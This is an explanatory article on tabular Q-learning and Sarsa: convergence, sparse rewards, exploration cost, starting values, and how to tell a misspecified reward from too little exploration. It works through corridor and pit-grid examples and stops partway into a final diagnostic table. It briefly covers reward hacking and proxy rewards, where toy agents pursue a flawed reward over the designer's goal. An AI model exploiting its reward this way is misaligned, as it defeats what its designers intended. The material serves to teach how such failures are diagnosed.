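# Reward misspecification and learning failure in tabular reinforcement learning

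## What does a tabular learner do with the rewards it receives?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards, without being told the correct action. Over many attempts, it comes to prefer the actions that led to larger total rewards. The simplest agents keep everything they have learned in a table, with one number for every pair of situation and action. Tables do not scale to large problems, but they are easy to read, and on a small grid a computer can work out the best behaviour exactly and compare it with what the agent learned. Two standard rules for filling in the table are Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, and Sarsa, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994.

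A tabular agent can fail for two unrelated reasons. The reward may give it too little information to ever find the goal, or it may favor something other than the goal, in which case better learning takes the agent further from what its designer wanted. Both failures can look the same from outside, with the agent wandering around a grid and never reaching the goal. They need very different remedies, though, because more exploration can't fix a reward for the wrong thing.

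### A corridor and its table

In a simple example, an agent moves along a one-row grid of three cells, A, B and C, with a goal to the right of C. The state is the cell the agent is in. In every state it has two actions, left and right, but moving left from A hits a wall and leaves it in A. Each episode starts in A and ends when the agent enters the goal, which earns a reward of 1. Every other step earns 0. A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action.

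The agent's task is to make the return large. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, each later reward multiplied by a further factor γ, the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal has a return of 1 from C, 0.9 from B and 0.81 from A. An agent in B that first steps back to A arrives two steps later and gets 0.729. Only discounting favours the shorter route here. With γ = 1, every walk that reaches the goal has a return of 1, regardless of its length. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so an agent in A or B has no reason to prefer either direction. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which presents a teaching tool built around a small grid, reports experiments in which Q-learning with γ = 0 never solved the task.

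The Q-table for the corridor has six entries, Q(s,a), one for each pair of state s and action a. Each entry is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. The agent uses the table to choose actions, usually by the ε-greedy rule. With probability ε it picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest entry. The random pick can also be the highest-valued action, so with m actions that action has probability 1 − ε + ε/m and each of the others has probability ε/m. In the corridor, with two actions and ε = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05.

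### The two update rules

After each step the agent has four items: the state s it was in, the action a it took, the reward r, and the new state s′. Q-learning changes one entry of the table:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ]

The quantity r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) is the target: the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best entry in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards the target; at α = 0.5 it moves half the way. Sarsa waits until the agent has chosen its next action a′ and uses that action's entry:

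Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Sarsa is named for what goes into its update: state, action, reward, state, action. It differs from Q-learning only in how it values the new state. Q-learning uses the new state's highest table entry, as if the agent will always take the highest-valued action from then on. Sarsa uses the entry for the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random and poor. Sarsa is called on-policy because it learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including its exploration. Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns the value of a different policy. If the agent never explores, it always takes the action with the highest entry, so the two rules are identical.

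The corridor can be worked through by hand with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all six entries starting at 0. Under both rules, every update on the first walk replaces 0 with 0, however much the agent wanders, until it steps from C into the goal. That step has a target of 1, since nothing follows the goal, so Q(C,right) becomes 0.5.

The Q-learning and Sarsa updates can first differ on the second walk. The agent steps right from B and arrives in C, where the entries are now 0.5 for right and 0 for left. Q-learning uses the larger entry, so its target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and Q(B,right) moves halfway there, to 0.225. Sarsa uses the entry for the action the agent takes next. If the agent goes right, the result is again 0.225. If it explores by stepping left, the target is 0.9 × 0 = 0 and Q(B,right) stays at 0. With ε = 0.1, the agent steps left one time in twenty, so Sarsa's first update brings this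 entry to about 0.214 on average. The difference is small, but further training does not remove it unless exploration falls to zero.

If every walk goes straight to the right, both rules produce the following entries.

| Entry | After walk 1 | After walk 2 | After walk 3 | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(A,right) | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.81 |
| Q(B,right) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Q(C,right) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |

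On these straight walks, the effect of the reward spreads backwards one cell at a time. The entry for the starting cell doesn't change until the agent has collected the reward twice.

### What the rules converge to

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that under Q-learning the table converges, with probability 1, to the optimal values, which are the returns that the best possible policy would earn. The proof assumes a finite Markov decision process, in which the odds of the next state and the average reward depend only on the present state and action. The rewards must be bounded, and the table must hold a separate entry for each state-action pair. The learning rates must shrink, but not too fast. For each pair, their sum must be infinite, so that updates can correct any bad starting value, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that chance fluctuations die out. A rate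 of 1/n at the nth update of a pair meets both conditions. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan concede that this last condition is strong, but argue that in a random environment no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one.

The theorem does not require the agent to act well while it learns, and the proof uses a card game that helps explain why. Each card records one step the agent has taken (state, action, reward, next state, learning rate), and the cards are stacked with the latest on top. To take an action in some state, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's learning rate. On heads, the player gets the card's reward and moves to its next state, with only the lower cards still in play. On tails, the player keeps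 searching down the deck, which ends with a card holding the table's initial entries. Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-table holds exactly the optimal values of this game. As the deck grows, the game's probabilities and rewards approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values approach the real ones. This happens regardless of why the agent took the recorded steps, so long as every state-action pair keeps turning up.

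The experiments in *Q-Learning Lab* are consistent with this. Q-learning converged even with ε = 1, where the agent moves entirely at random. In a run of 50,000 episodes with ε = 0.3 and learning rates that shrank as the theorem requires, the remaining errors were all in states far from the start, which the agent seldom visited. The "without end" condition applies to each table entry separately, so even a long run can approximate it well for states near the start and poorly for distant ones.

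Sarsa needs more conditions than Q-learning to converge, because its target depends on what the agent does. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that Sarsa's table also converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and its choices become greedy in the limit. The proof also assumes that every state can lead to every other, that values are stored in a table, that learning rates are as in the Q-learning theorem, and that rewards have finite variance. It treats Sarsa's target as Q-learning's target plus a correction, γ[Q(s′,a′) − max_b Q(s′,b)]. The correction is zero whenever the next action is greedy, so as exploration fades, Sarsa's update approaches Q-learning's.

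A schedule has to meet both demands, which pull in opposite directions. Singh and colleagues show that ε = c/n works, where n is the number of visits to the state so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, so every action still gets infinitely many tries, but the sum grows very slowly. In the corridor with c = 0.5, an action that ranks second throughout is tried about 1.9 times on average in the first 1,000 visits to its state. The theorem holds for this agent, but it would be unwise to rely on it for a run of ordinary length.

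Singh and colleagues prove that if ε stays fixed, as in many experiments, but the learning rates still shrink, Sarsa converges to the values of the best policy among those that explore in the prescribed way. In the corridor with ε fixed at 0.1, Q(B,right) tends to about 0.891 instead of 0.9 and Q(A,right) to about 0.794 instead of 0.81, because the agent sometimes steps the wrong way. Right remains the better action in every cell, so the lower values do no harm here. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) applies the same result to several agents that learn side by side. Its agents keep exploring at a fixed ε, and its target is the best policy under that exploration rather than the unrestricted optimum.

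Lower values can also change the ranking of actions. Singh and colleagues give an environment with three states and two actions, l and r, again with γ = 0.9. For an agent that does not explore, r is the better action in one of the states, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9 for l. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory, the risk from a random choice in another state makes l better, at 58.8 against 58.6. Q-learning finds the first answer, and Sarsa with fixed exploration finds the second. Both are correct because the two methods solve different problems. On grids where a wrong step brings a large penalty, such as the cliff-walking task, this difference affects how the agent behaves during training.

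Some exploration is necessary under either rule. Suppose the corridor agent has ε = 0 and breaks ties by going left. It walks into the wall in A for ever, every entry stays at 0, and Q(A,right) never reaches its optimal value of 0.81. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) reports the same kind of failure in a simulation, where Q-learning without exploration did not converge. For values of ε between 0.01 and 0.1, it also found that smaller values slowed progress but brought the agent's final behaviour, random steps included, closer to the optimum.

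### From what the designer wants to what the agent does

"The agent learned the wrong thing" can mean several things, and the corridor is small enough to pull them apart.

The intended goal is what the designer wants done, whether or not the reward expresses it. Here, the designer wants the agent to reach the goal cell quickly. The written reward is the function the agent trains on, which gives 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise. Together with γ and the layout of the grid, it determines an optimal policy, which is to go right in every cell. The learned policy is to take the action with the highest value in the current table. After the first walk, that action is right in C, but both actions in A and B still have value 0. After three straight walks, it is right in every cell. The policy is then already optimal, even though Q(A,right) is 0.101 and its true value is 0.81, because the greedy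 choice depends only on which action has the highest value in each state.

A reward is misspecified if the optimal policy under it is not what the designer intended. An exploration failure occurs when the learner has not found that optimal policy because it has not tried enough actions. Both problems can be present at once, and an exploration failure can even hide a misspecified reward, since an agent that has not yet found the unwanted optimum may appear to behave as intended.

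The policy in the table is also distinct from the agent's behavior during training. In the main experiments on the plain grid in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), the Q-learning agent trained with ε = 1, so it chose every step at random. Every 1,000 steps, the experimenters switched exploration off and measured how long the greedy policy took to reach the goal. Only these tests could show improvement, because the training steps stayed random regardless of what the agent had learned.

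### Proxy, uninformative and sparse rewards

A proxy reward is a reward for something that the designer assumes goes along with the intended goal. Suppose the corridor gave a reward of 1 for every step to the right and 0 for every step to the left, on the assumption that rightward steps are progress. From C, entering the goal earns 1 and ends the walk. Stepping back to B and then forward to C, over and over, earns 1 on every second step, and with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74, so the optimal policy never enters the goal. If each step to the left instead gives a reward of −1, the same loop has a return of about −0.53, and walking to the goal is optimal again. Whether a proxy reward is misspecified therefore depends on what its optimal policy does, which anyone can compute on a grid before training starts.

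An uninformative reward gives every policy the same return. For example, if the reward is 0 everywhere in a grid, including at the goal, every policy is optimal and no learning rule could use the reward to choose between them. A constant reward can still be informative if the episode ends at the goal. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9, the direct route from A has a return of −2.71 and never arriving has a return of −10, so the best policy is to take the direct route. With a reward of +1 per step, the signs reverse and the best policy is never to reach the goal.

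A sparse reward is the same at every step except at rare events, such as reaching the goal. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses a typical case, an open 8 × 8 grid in which the agent receives a reward on reaching the goal cell and 0 until then. The optimal policy under such a reward goes to the goal, and it takes a shortest path if γ is below 1. But until the agent first reaches the goal, it receives the same rewards as it would on a grid with an uninformative reward. If the table starts at 0, it stays at 0 during this time, and ε-greedy choice among equal entries is a random walk.

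## Why does learning stall when the only reward is at the goal?

On a grid where only the goal gives a reward, an agent whose action values start at 0 learns nothing from Sarsa or Q-learning until it first reaches the goal. All its values stay at 0 until then, so if it breaks ties at random, it moves at random. How long it takes to reach the goal depends on the shape of the state space.

### How long the first success takes

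Whitehead's *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning* (1991) analyses how this affects a Q-learner. It assumes deterministic actions, a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise, and no state more than k steps from the goal. In its idealised state spaces, the number of actions that lead one step towards the goal is the same in every state closer than k, as is the number that lead one step away and the number that leave the distance unchanged. At distance k, the actions that would otherwise lead away also leave the distance unchanged. Only the distance to the goal then matters, so the agent's wandering reduces to a walk along a line.

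Let P+ be the chance that a random action takes the agent further from the goal rather than closer, leaving aside actions that do neither. Whitehead proved a lower bound on the expected time to learn an optimal path. The bound grows exponentially with k if P+ is above 1/2, linearly if P+ is 1/2, and more slowly than linearly if P+ is below 1/2.

The walk can be worked through by hand. Let h(j) be the expected number of steps to get from distance j to distance j − 1. At distance k an outward action changes nothing, so the agent just waits for an inward one, and h(k) = 1/P−. Anywhere else, an outward step also costs the agent the trip back from j + 1:

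h(j) = 1/P− + (P+/P−) h(j+1)

An agent that starts 10 steps from the goal needs h(10) + h(9) + … + h(1) steps on average to reach it. With k = 20 and P+ = 0.5, h(20) is 2, h(19) is 4, and so on up to h(1) = 40, so the terms from h(10) to h(1) add up to 310. With P+ = 0.6, the total is about 49,000.

| Furthest distance k | P+ = 0.4 | P+ = 0.5 | P+ = 0.51 | P+ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 310 | 436 | 49,000 |
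| 30 | 50 | 510 | 896 | 2.8 million |
| 40 | 50 | 710 | 1,583 | 163 million |

The start is 10 steps from the goal in every row, and the rows differ only in how much room the agent has to wander. With P+ = 0.6, every 10 extra steps of room multiply the search time by about 58. Actions that leave the distance to the goal unchanged increase all of these figures, by half if they make up a third of the choices.

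Whitehead thought P+ was likely to be above 1/2 in many interesting problems. A robot that fits engine parts together at random will mostly do something useless or something it later has to undo. He conceded that engine assembly does not meet his definitions exactly, but considered the approximation reasonable.

A programmer can also create the bad case accidentally by breaking ties in favor of the first action in a list, as many programs do. Suppose that action is "left" in the three-cell corridor, where the goal is to the right, and ε is 0.1. While all entries are 0, the agent goes left 95% of the time, so P+ is 0.95. The formula gives 20 + 400 + 7,620 = 8,040 steps to the first success, compared with 12 steps with random tie-breaking.

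### Why open grids are easier

On an open grid, a random step is about as likely to take the agent closer to the goal as farther away. Most cells share neither a row nor a column with the goal, and from these, two of the four moves lead closer and two lead away. From the other cells, only one move leads closer and three lead away.

A small space also limits how often P+ can exceed 1/2. Suppose every outward action has its own inward action that reverses it. Then as many actions lead from distance j to distance j + 1 as lead back, so there must be P+/P− times as many states at the greater distance. With P+ = 0.6, there are 1.5 times as many states at each further step, and over 2,000 times as many at distance 20 as at distance 1. No flat grid has room for that many. Such a space takes exponentially long to search partly because it has exponentially many states. For a small space to take that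 long, several outward actions must share the same inward action, or some moves must have no direct way back.

*When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) gives a precise condition under which no state is exponentially rare in a random walk. The condition is that actions are locally symmetric, meaning that for any two states, each action leading from the first to the second can be paired with an action leading back with the same probability. A random walk under such actions is equivalent to one on an undirected graph, where the share of time spent in a state depends on how many connections it has. On a grid with four actions per cell, where a move into a wall leaves the agent in place, every cell gets an equal share in the long run.

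The long-run share of time an agent spends in a state does not by itself determine how soon it gets there. Liu and Brunskill's main theorem bounds the covering length, the number of steps after which a random walk has tried every action in every state with probability at least 1/2. The bound depends on how rarely the walk visits its rarest state and how narrow the worst bottleneck is. If neither is exponentially bad, an agent can explore at random for a polynomial number of steps, switch to greedy choice, and do nearly as well as possible. A one-cell doorway between two rooms slows the search but does not make it take exponentially long. Liu and Brunskill count most grid worlds among the easy cases, along with the four-rooms and Taxi tasks, both common tests in reinforcement learning.

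*Easy and Hard Testbeds for Real-Time Search Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) describes two other kinds of small state space that are hard. In a "reset" space, every state except the start has an action that sends the agent back to the start. In a "quicksand" space, the agent can recover from any mistake in one step, but every state has more actions leading away from the goal than towards it. Koenig and Simmons studied edge counting, a deterministic version of a random walk in which the agent takes whichever action it has taken least often in its current state. With n states, edge counting can take 3 × 2ⁿ⁻² − 2 steps to reach the goal in a reset space and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 3n − 1 in a quicksand space. For 20 states, that is about 786,000 and 2.1 million steps.

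In an undirected space, the same method never needs more than ed − d² steps, where e is the total number of state-action pairs and d is the distance from start to goal. From corner to corner of an open 8 × 8 grid, the limit is 256 × 14 − 14² = 3,388. Koenig and Simmons concluded that ordinary grid worlds cannot distinguish good exploration methods from bad ones, since even a poor method performs adequately. Success on such a grid is therefore weak evidence that a learner explores well. A grid with one-way doors, or with a cliff that returns the agent to the start, is a more demanding test.

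### A penalty for every step

Whitehead's bound applies to a particular combination of reward and starting table values. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a small change to either removes the exponential growth. In the version they analysed most fully, the agent receives −1 for every action, all entries start at 0, and the agent always takes the action with the highest entry.

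In the corridor, take α = 1 and γ = 1, and let the agent break ties by going left, which kept it at the wall for ever under the original reward with ε = 0. With the step penalty, it bumps into the wall once and Q(A,left) drops to −1. The entry for right is still 0, so the agent goes right to B. There it tries left first, returns to A and hits the wall once more before going back to B. The entries for going left in A and B are now both −2, so it moves on to C. It goes back to B once, returns to C, and enters the goal on its ninth step. Trying an unhelpful action lowers that action's entry, so the untried actions end up with the highest values. The penalty does not change which route the agent should learn, because the shortest path to the goal is still optimal in a deterministic grid.

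Reaching the goal takes at most on the order of n³ steps, where n is the number of states. The proof assumes that actions are deterministic, that every state can be reached from every other, and that different actions in a state lead to different states.

The bound is tight. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) gives an example with states numbered from 1 to n and the goal at n. In each state, one action leads to the next state and the others lead back to each of the lower-numbered states. An agent that doesn't know where an action leads until it tries it may, with bad luck, try all the backward ones first. From state 3 it goes back to 2, returns, goes back to 1, walks up to 3 again, and only then finds the way to 4. There are about n²/2 actions to try, and most of them require a long walk back. The total is n³/6 − n/6 steps, or 1,330 for 20 states. Any method that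 starts without knowledge of the actions, not just Q-learning, can take this many steps.

A map of where actions lead still helps in other state spaces. Koenig and Simmons compared Q-learning with a variant that tries new actions in the same order but records where each one led, so it can take the shortest known route to the next untried action. In one family of state spaces with n states, Q-learning can need about n³/16 steps, while the variant needs at most about 3n²/8. For 101 states, the exact formulas give 62,475 steps for Q-learning and 3,974 for the variant.

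The step penalty does not always beat wandering, either. On a line of 20 states with the goal two steps from the start, a learner closely related to this Q-learner can take 344 steps, whereas edge counting takes at most 72. The penalty has its advantage in spaces where wandering is exponentially slow, which do not include open grids.

### Starting values and the circling agent

The reward of −1 works because the table's starting values are higher than the true values under that reward. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that changing the starting values can have the same effect as changing the reward. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2006) gave a general rule relating the two in *Reward function and initial values*.

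Suppose every step earns the same reward r, except the step into the goal, and every entry starts at Q₀. The first update of an entry away from the goal gives

Q(s,a) ← Q₀ + α(1 − γ) [ r/(1 − γ) − Q₀ ]

The return from receiving r forever is r/(1 − γ). If Q₀ is above this value, trying an action for the first time lowers its Q-value, so the agent prefers untried actions. Matignon and colleagues call this systematic exploration. If Q₀ equals r/(1 − γ), the Q-value does not change and the agent moves at random. If Q₀ is below it, trying an action for the first time raises its Q-value, so the agent prefers actions it has already tried and keeps revisiting the same states.

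Koenig and Simmons's remedy is a case of systematic exploration. With r = −1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold r/(1 − γ) is −10, and a table of zeros is well above it. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the threshold is exactly 0, which is why a table of zeros produces a random walk.

In the circling case, the fault lies in the starting table, though it is easy to mistake for a bad reward. Suppose a designer adds 0.05 to every ordinary step in the corridor, keeps a reward of 1 for the goal, and sets γ = 0.9. The threshold is 0.5, and the goal is worth more than that, so the optimal policy still goes straight to the goal. But starting values of zero are now too low. An agent that bumps into the wall in A with α = 0.1 raises that entry to 0.005. Bumping into the wall then has the highest value of any action in A, so the agent repeats it until a random exploratory action moves it on. If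 the step reward were 0.2, the threshold would be 2, and avoiding the goal would be optimal.

Matignon and colleagues tested the rule in a 20 × 20 maze where a simulated mouse starts at cell (2, 2) and looks for cheese at (14, 14). Each move succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise puts the mouse in a random cell next to the intended one. They used Q-learning with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a reward of 1 at the cheese and 0 elsewhere, and averaged 50 runs. In the first trials, the mouse reached the cheese sooner with initial Q-values above 0 than with initial Q-values of 0. After some trials, the mouse with the higher initial values kept exploring and took more steps to the cheese than the other. Raising the initial values further made it explore more.

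The optimism lasts so long because each update removes only a small fraction of an entry's excess. Where neighbouring entries are about equal, the update formula makes that fraction α(1 − γ), which is 1% with these settings. An entry therefore needs about 69 updates to lose half its excess, and a maze of this size has well over a thousand entries.

Matignon and colleagues left out the runs with starting values below 0 because the mouse took too long to reach the cheese. That slowness fits their prediction, but without results from those runs, there is no measurement of how bad the circling is.

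Uneven starting values gave the best results in the maze. The table's entries began above 0 but no higher than 0.001, with the highest values for cells near the cheese. The mouse learned much faster than it did from a table of zeros, and dead ends caused no lasting trouble because training gradually overwrote the starting values. A reward for being close to the cheese, by contrast, continued throughout training and could trap the mouse in a dead end.

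### After the first success

Reaching the goal once changes very little in the value table. As in the corridor, value moves back only one cell per direct walk, so if the start is 40 steps from the goal, its value first changes on the 40th walk. A wandering agent can spread value to more cells per walk, since it may enter the already updated region several times, but its walks are longer.

The first nonzero value at the start can be extremely small, about 10⁻¹⁶⁰ with α = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99. A greedy agent can still use it, because the agent only compares values and the alternatives are 0.

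Eligibility traces speed up this stage. A trace is a second number for each state-action pair that records how recently the agent used it. In the simplest version, the agent sets the latest pair's trace to 1 at each step and multiplies all the others by γλ, where λ is between 0 and 1. It computes the usual error, the target minus the old entry, and adjusts every entry in the table by α times the error times that entry's trace. With λ = 0, this is the one-step rule.

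If the first walk through the corridor goes straight to the goal, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.9, the error on the last step is 1. The traces for going right in C, B and A are then 1, 0.81 and about 0.656, so the entries for those moves become 0.5, 0.405 and 0.328. The one-step rule would have changed only the entry for C.

Traces also give credit to detours. If the agent had stepped back from B to A once, Q(B,left) would have risen to about 0.266. That is less than the 0.405 for going right because the detour came earlier, so the ranking of actions in B would still be correct.

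Sarsa can let a trace run through exploratory actions because it learns the value of a policy that explores. Watkins's version of Q-learning with traces cuts the trace whenever the agent takes a non-greedy action, because what follows is no longer evidence about the greedy policy. An agent that explores a lot therefore benefits less from traces under Q-learning. Before the first success, the cut makes no difference because all entries are tied and every action counts as greedy. No kind of trace shortens the wait for that success, since there is no error to pass back until the agent reaches the goal.

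### Sending the agent back to the start

Returning the agent to the start at random can help it both find the goal and spread the goal's value to other states. The main experiments in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) used an open 120 × 120 grid with the start and goal 40 steps apart, a reward of 1 at the goal and a Q-table that began at zero. Before each training step, the experimenters returned the Q-learning agent to the start with a fixed probability, without updating or erasing its Q-table. They ran each setting with 2,048 random seeds and counted it as solved when the median greedy test run took at most 44 steps.

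Resets shorten a random search when the agent has strayed far from the goal and lengthen it when the agent is close. To measure this effect alone, the experimenters sent 20,000 non-learning random walkers through the same grid. Moderate reset rates helped these walkers, but resets helped the learning agent more at every rate tested. Since the learning agent also moved at random throughout training, its extra gain had to come from how value spread through the table.

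The experimenters measured that spread by recording how close to the start the nearest non-zero entry was. After the same number of completed episodes, more frequent resets had brought non-zero entries closer to the start. Resets eliminate long, roundabout walks, and the shorter walks that remain carry value further towards the start. Very frequent resets still slowed learning overall because the agent seldom reached the goal.

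The benefit of resetting depends on grid size. On a 60 × 60 grid with the same distance between start and goal, resets slowed both random search and learning, though they hurt learning less. The walls of this smaller grid already keep a walker from straying far. On the large grid, resetting at regular intervals gave a higher peak speed than resetting at random, but over a narrower range of rates, so it is riskier when the right interval is unknown.

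A further experiment in the study used a neural network instead of a table, on a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. Moderate reset rates sped up learning when the only reward was at the goal, but with a penalty of −1 per step, the learning curves for different reset rates largely overlapped. The penalty had already made exploration much less of an obstacle, so there was little left for resets to improve.

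### Exploration with a polynomial guarantee

Koenig and Simmons's n³ bound requires deterministic actions. When moves can fail at random, one disappointing result is weak evidence against an action, so a learner needs to try it repeatedly before giving up on it. Setting the table's starting values high enough can prevent random outcomes from lowering an entry too early. Liu and Brunskill cite an earlier proof by Even-Dar and Mansour that purely greedy Q-learning then needs only a polynomial number of samples. However, the starting values have to exceed the largest possible return by a factor that grows with every planned update, reaching about 38,000 for 100 updates per entry at α = 0.1. Liu and Brunskill object that such a table would make the agent explore far too aggressively in practice.

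Other methods keep track of where they need more data. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) analyses two of them. R-MAX counts how often it has tried each action in each state, estimates the rewards and transitions from those trials, and plans as if any action it has tried too few times led to the highest possible return. Delayed Q-learning keeps only a table of action values, which all start at the highest possible return, and lowers a value only after collecting a batch of samples for it.

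The guarantee concerns the number of steps on which the agent acts badly. Choose an acceptable shortfall η and a failure probability δ. A step counts as bad if the agent's current policy would earn at least η less than the optimal return from where it stands. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps over the agent's whole life stays below a polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/η, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The bad steps may come at any time. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out logarithmic factors, Strehl and colleagues give these limits:

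- R-MAX: S²A / (η³(1 − γ)⁶)
- Delayed Q-learning: SA / (η⁴(1 − γ)⁸)

They also prove that in some environments any method must take on the order of (SA/η²) ln(S/δ) bad steps, so Delayed Q-learning's dependence on the number of states is close to the best possible. Its guarantee is also stronger than the convergence theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa, which don't limit how long the agent may take.

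These bounds, however, are useless as forecasts. On the 120 × 120 grid with γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the formulas give about 8 × 10²³ bad steps for R-MAX and 6 × 10²⁴ for Delayed Q-learning. The Q-learners in the resetting study, which moved at random, trained for at most 2 million steps. Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case bounds can be far too conservative for the environments people use. The guarantee matters most in environments such as reset or quicksand spaces, where a random walker's search time can double with every added state and so can eventually exceed any polynomial bound.

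## How can one tell a wrong reward from a learner that has not explored enough?

An agent that keeps ending up in the wrong place may have a wrong reward, or it may not have learned to maximise the reward it has. On a small grid, one can tell which by computing the best policy for the reward as written and checking whether it leads to the same place. Ekkachai Jueng did this in *Q-Learning Lab*, in an experiment where two edits to a single reward produced the same behaviour for opposite reasons.

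### The pit experiment

The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid, (0, 0), and the goal is in the opposite corner, (4, 4). The cells (1, 3) and (3, 1) are pits, and (1, 1) and (2, 3) are walls. Entering the goal or a pit ends the episode. The goal earns +10, a pit normally earns −10, and every other step earns −0.1. Moves are deterministic. The shortest routes to the goal take eight steps, and eight of them avoid the pits and walls.

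With these rewards, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.3, Q-learning found an optimal route within 600 episodes. Jueng then changed only the pit reward and trained for 600 episodes with each of 10 random seeds per setting. At both +5 and +20, the learned policy led into a pit for all 10 seeds. At +5, 100% of the training episodes ended in a pit.

Value iteration distinguishes the two cases. It requires a complete description of the moves and rewards in advance. It gives each state a provisional value V(s), then repeatedly replaces it with the largest r + γV(s′) that any action offers, until the values stop changing. The optimal policy it found at +5 still goes to the goal, so the agent had failed to find the best policy under its own reward. At +20, the optimal policy goes to the nearest pit, so the agent had learned the task correctly and the reward was misspecified.

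Jueng admits to first interpreting the +5 result as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. The study is a teaching paper about one deterministic grid, so "10 out of 10" is weak evidence of how often such traps occur elsewhere. But the values of the two routes are easy to check by hand.

### Where the threshold lies

On the way to the goal, the agent pays 0.1 seven times and then receives 10:

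−0.1(1 + γ + … + γ⁶) + 10γ⁷ = −0.603 + 6.983 = 6.380

Either pit is four steps from the start. If a pit pays R, the route to it is worth

−0.1(1 + γ + γ²) + γ³R = −0.2853 + 0.8574R

This comes to 4.00 for R = 5 and 16.86 for R = 20. The two routes have equal value when R = (6.380 + 0.2853)/0.8574 = 7.774, which matches the threshold Jueng found numerically.

The threshold is also the value of walking to the goal from a cell beside a pit. Every route to the goal passes through one of four such cells, each three steps from the start. There, the agent can enter the pit and receive R immediately or walk five more steps to the goal, which is worth 7.774. If R is +20, even an agent next to the goal should turn away from it, because a pit three steps away is worth 17.9 and the goal is worth only 10.

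The answer depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards. The threshold rises to 9.6 with γ = 1 and falls to about 0.44 with γ = 0.5, at which point a pit reward of +5 becomes misspecified. Diagnosing an agent by computing the optimum therefore requires using the γ that the agent trained with.

### How a nearby pit hides the goal

The table starts at zero and every step gives a reward of -0.1, so the agent tends to try new actions until it first falls into a +5 pit. With the tool's default learning rate of 0.3, that fall raises the entry for the step from 0 to 1.5, while the other entries in the cell are at zero or slightly below. The next time the agent is in that cell, stepping into the pit has the highest value. Falling in also ends the episode, so the agent doesn't see what lies beyond the pit, and each further fall spreads the pit's value back towards the start.

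A random walker on this grid would reach the goal before either pit in about 5.5% of episodes, or about 33 times in 600. The ε-greedy agent does far worse once the pit's value has spread through the table. Each eight-step route to the goal then contains at least four moves that go against the greedy choice, each with a probability of 0.3/4 = 0.075. The other four moves each have a probability of at most 0.775. The chance of following a given route is therefore at most 0.075⁴ × 0.775⁴, or about 1 in 88,000 per episode. Over 600 episodes, the chance of following any of the eight routes at least once is at most roughly one in twenty, and longer routes add only a little.

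More random exploration might therefore have helped the agent find the optimum, but Jueng varied ε only with the pit at −10, where every value tried led to the optimum. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, a 2023 tutorial, similarly notes that in a grid with a low-reward goal and a high-reward goal, a non-zero ε makes the agent more likely to discover the better one. The pit experiment shows that a non-zero ε can still be much too small.

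Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, explain such traps in general. An ε-greedy agent collects most of its data close to its current greedy policy. How easily it discovers a better policy depends on that policy's advantage in return divided by √c, where c measures how much more often the better policy visits the relevant states and actions than the exploring agent does. In the +5 grid, the advantage is 6.38 − 4.00 = 2.38, but c is over 10,000, so the quotient is only about 0.02. Dann and colleagues prove that the number of episodes in which an agent may run poor policies grows with the inverse square of this quotient. In one of their grids, a trail of small rewards leads to the wrong corner, and an agent that has learned to follow it needs exponentially many episodes to find the goal.

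This is consistent with Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem, which assumes that the agent tries every action infinitely many times. With ε fixed at 0.3 and suitable learning rates, the agent would eventually learn to pass the pits if training never stopped. But by the estimate above, it would need on the order of 10,000 episodes or more to reach the goal for the first time, and the goal's value would then have to spread back to the cells beside the pits.

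### Two comparisons

The general test is to compare the learned policy with the optimal policy under the written reward, and then compare that optimal policy with the intended goal.

| Is the learned policy optimal under the written reward? | Is that optimum what the designer intended? | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
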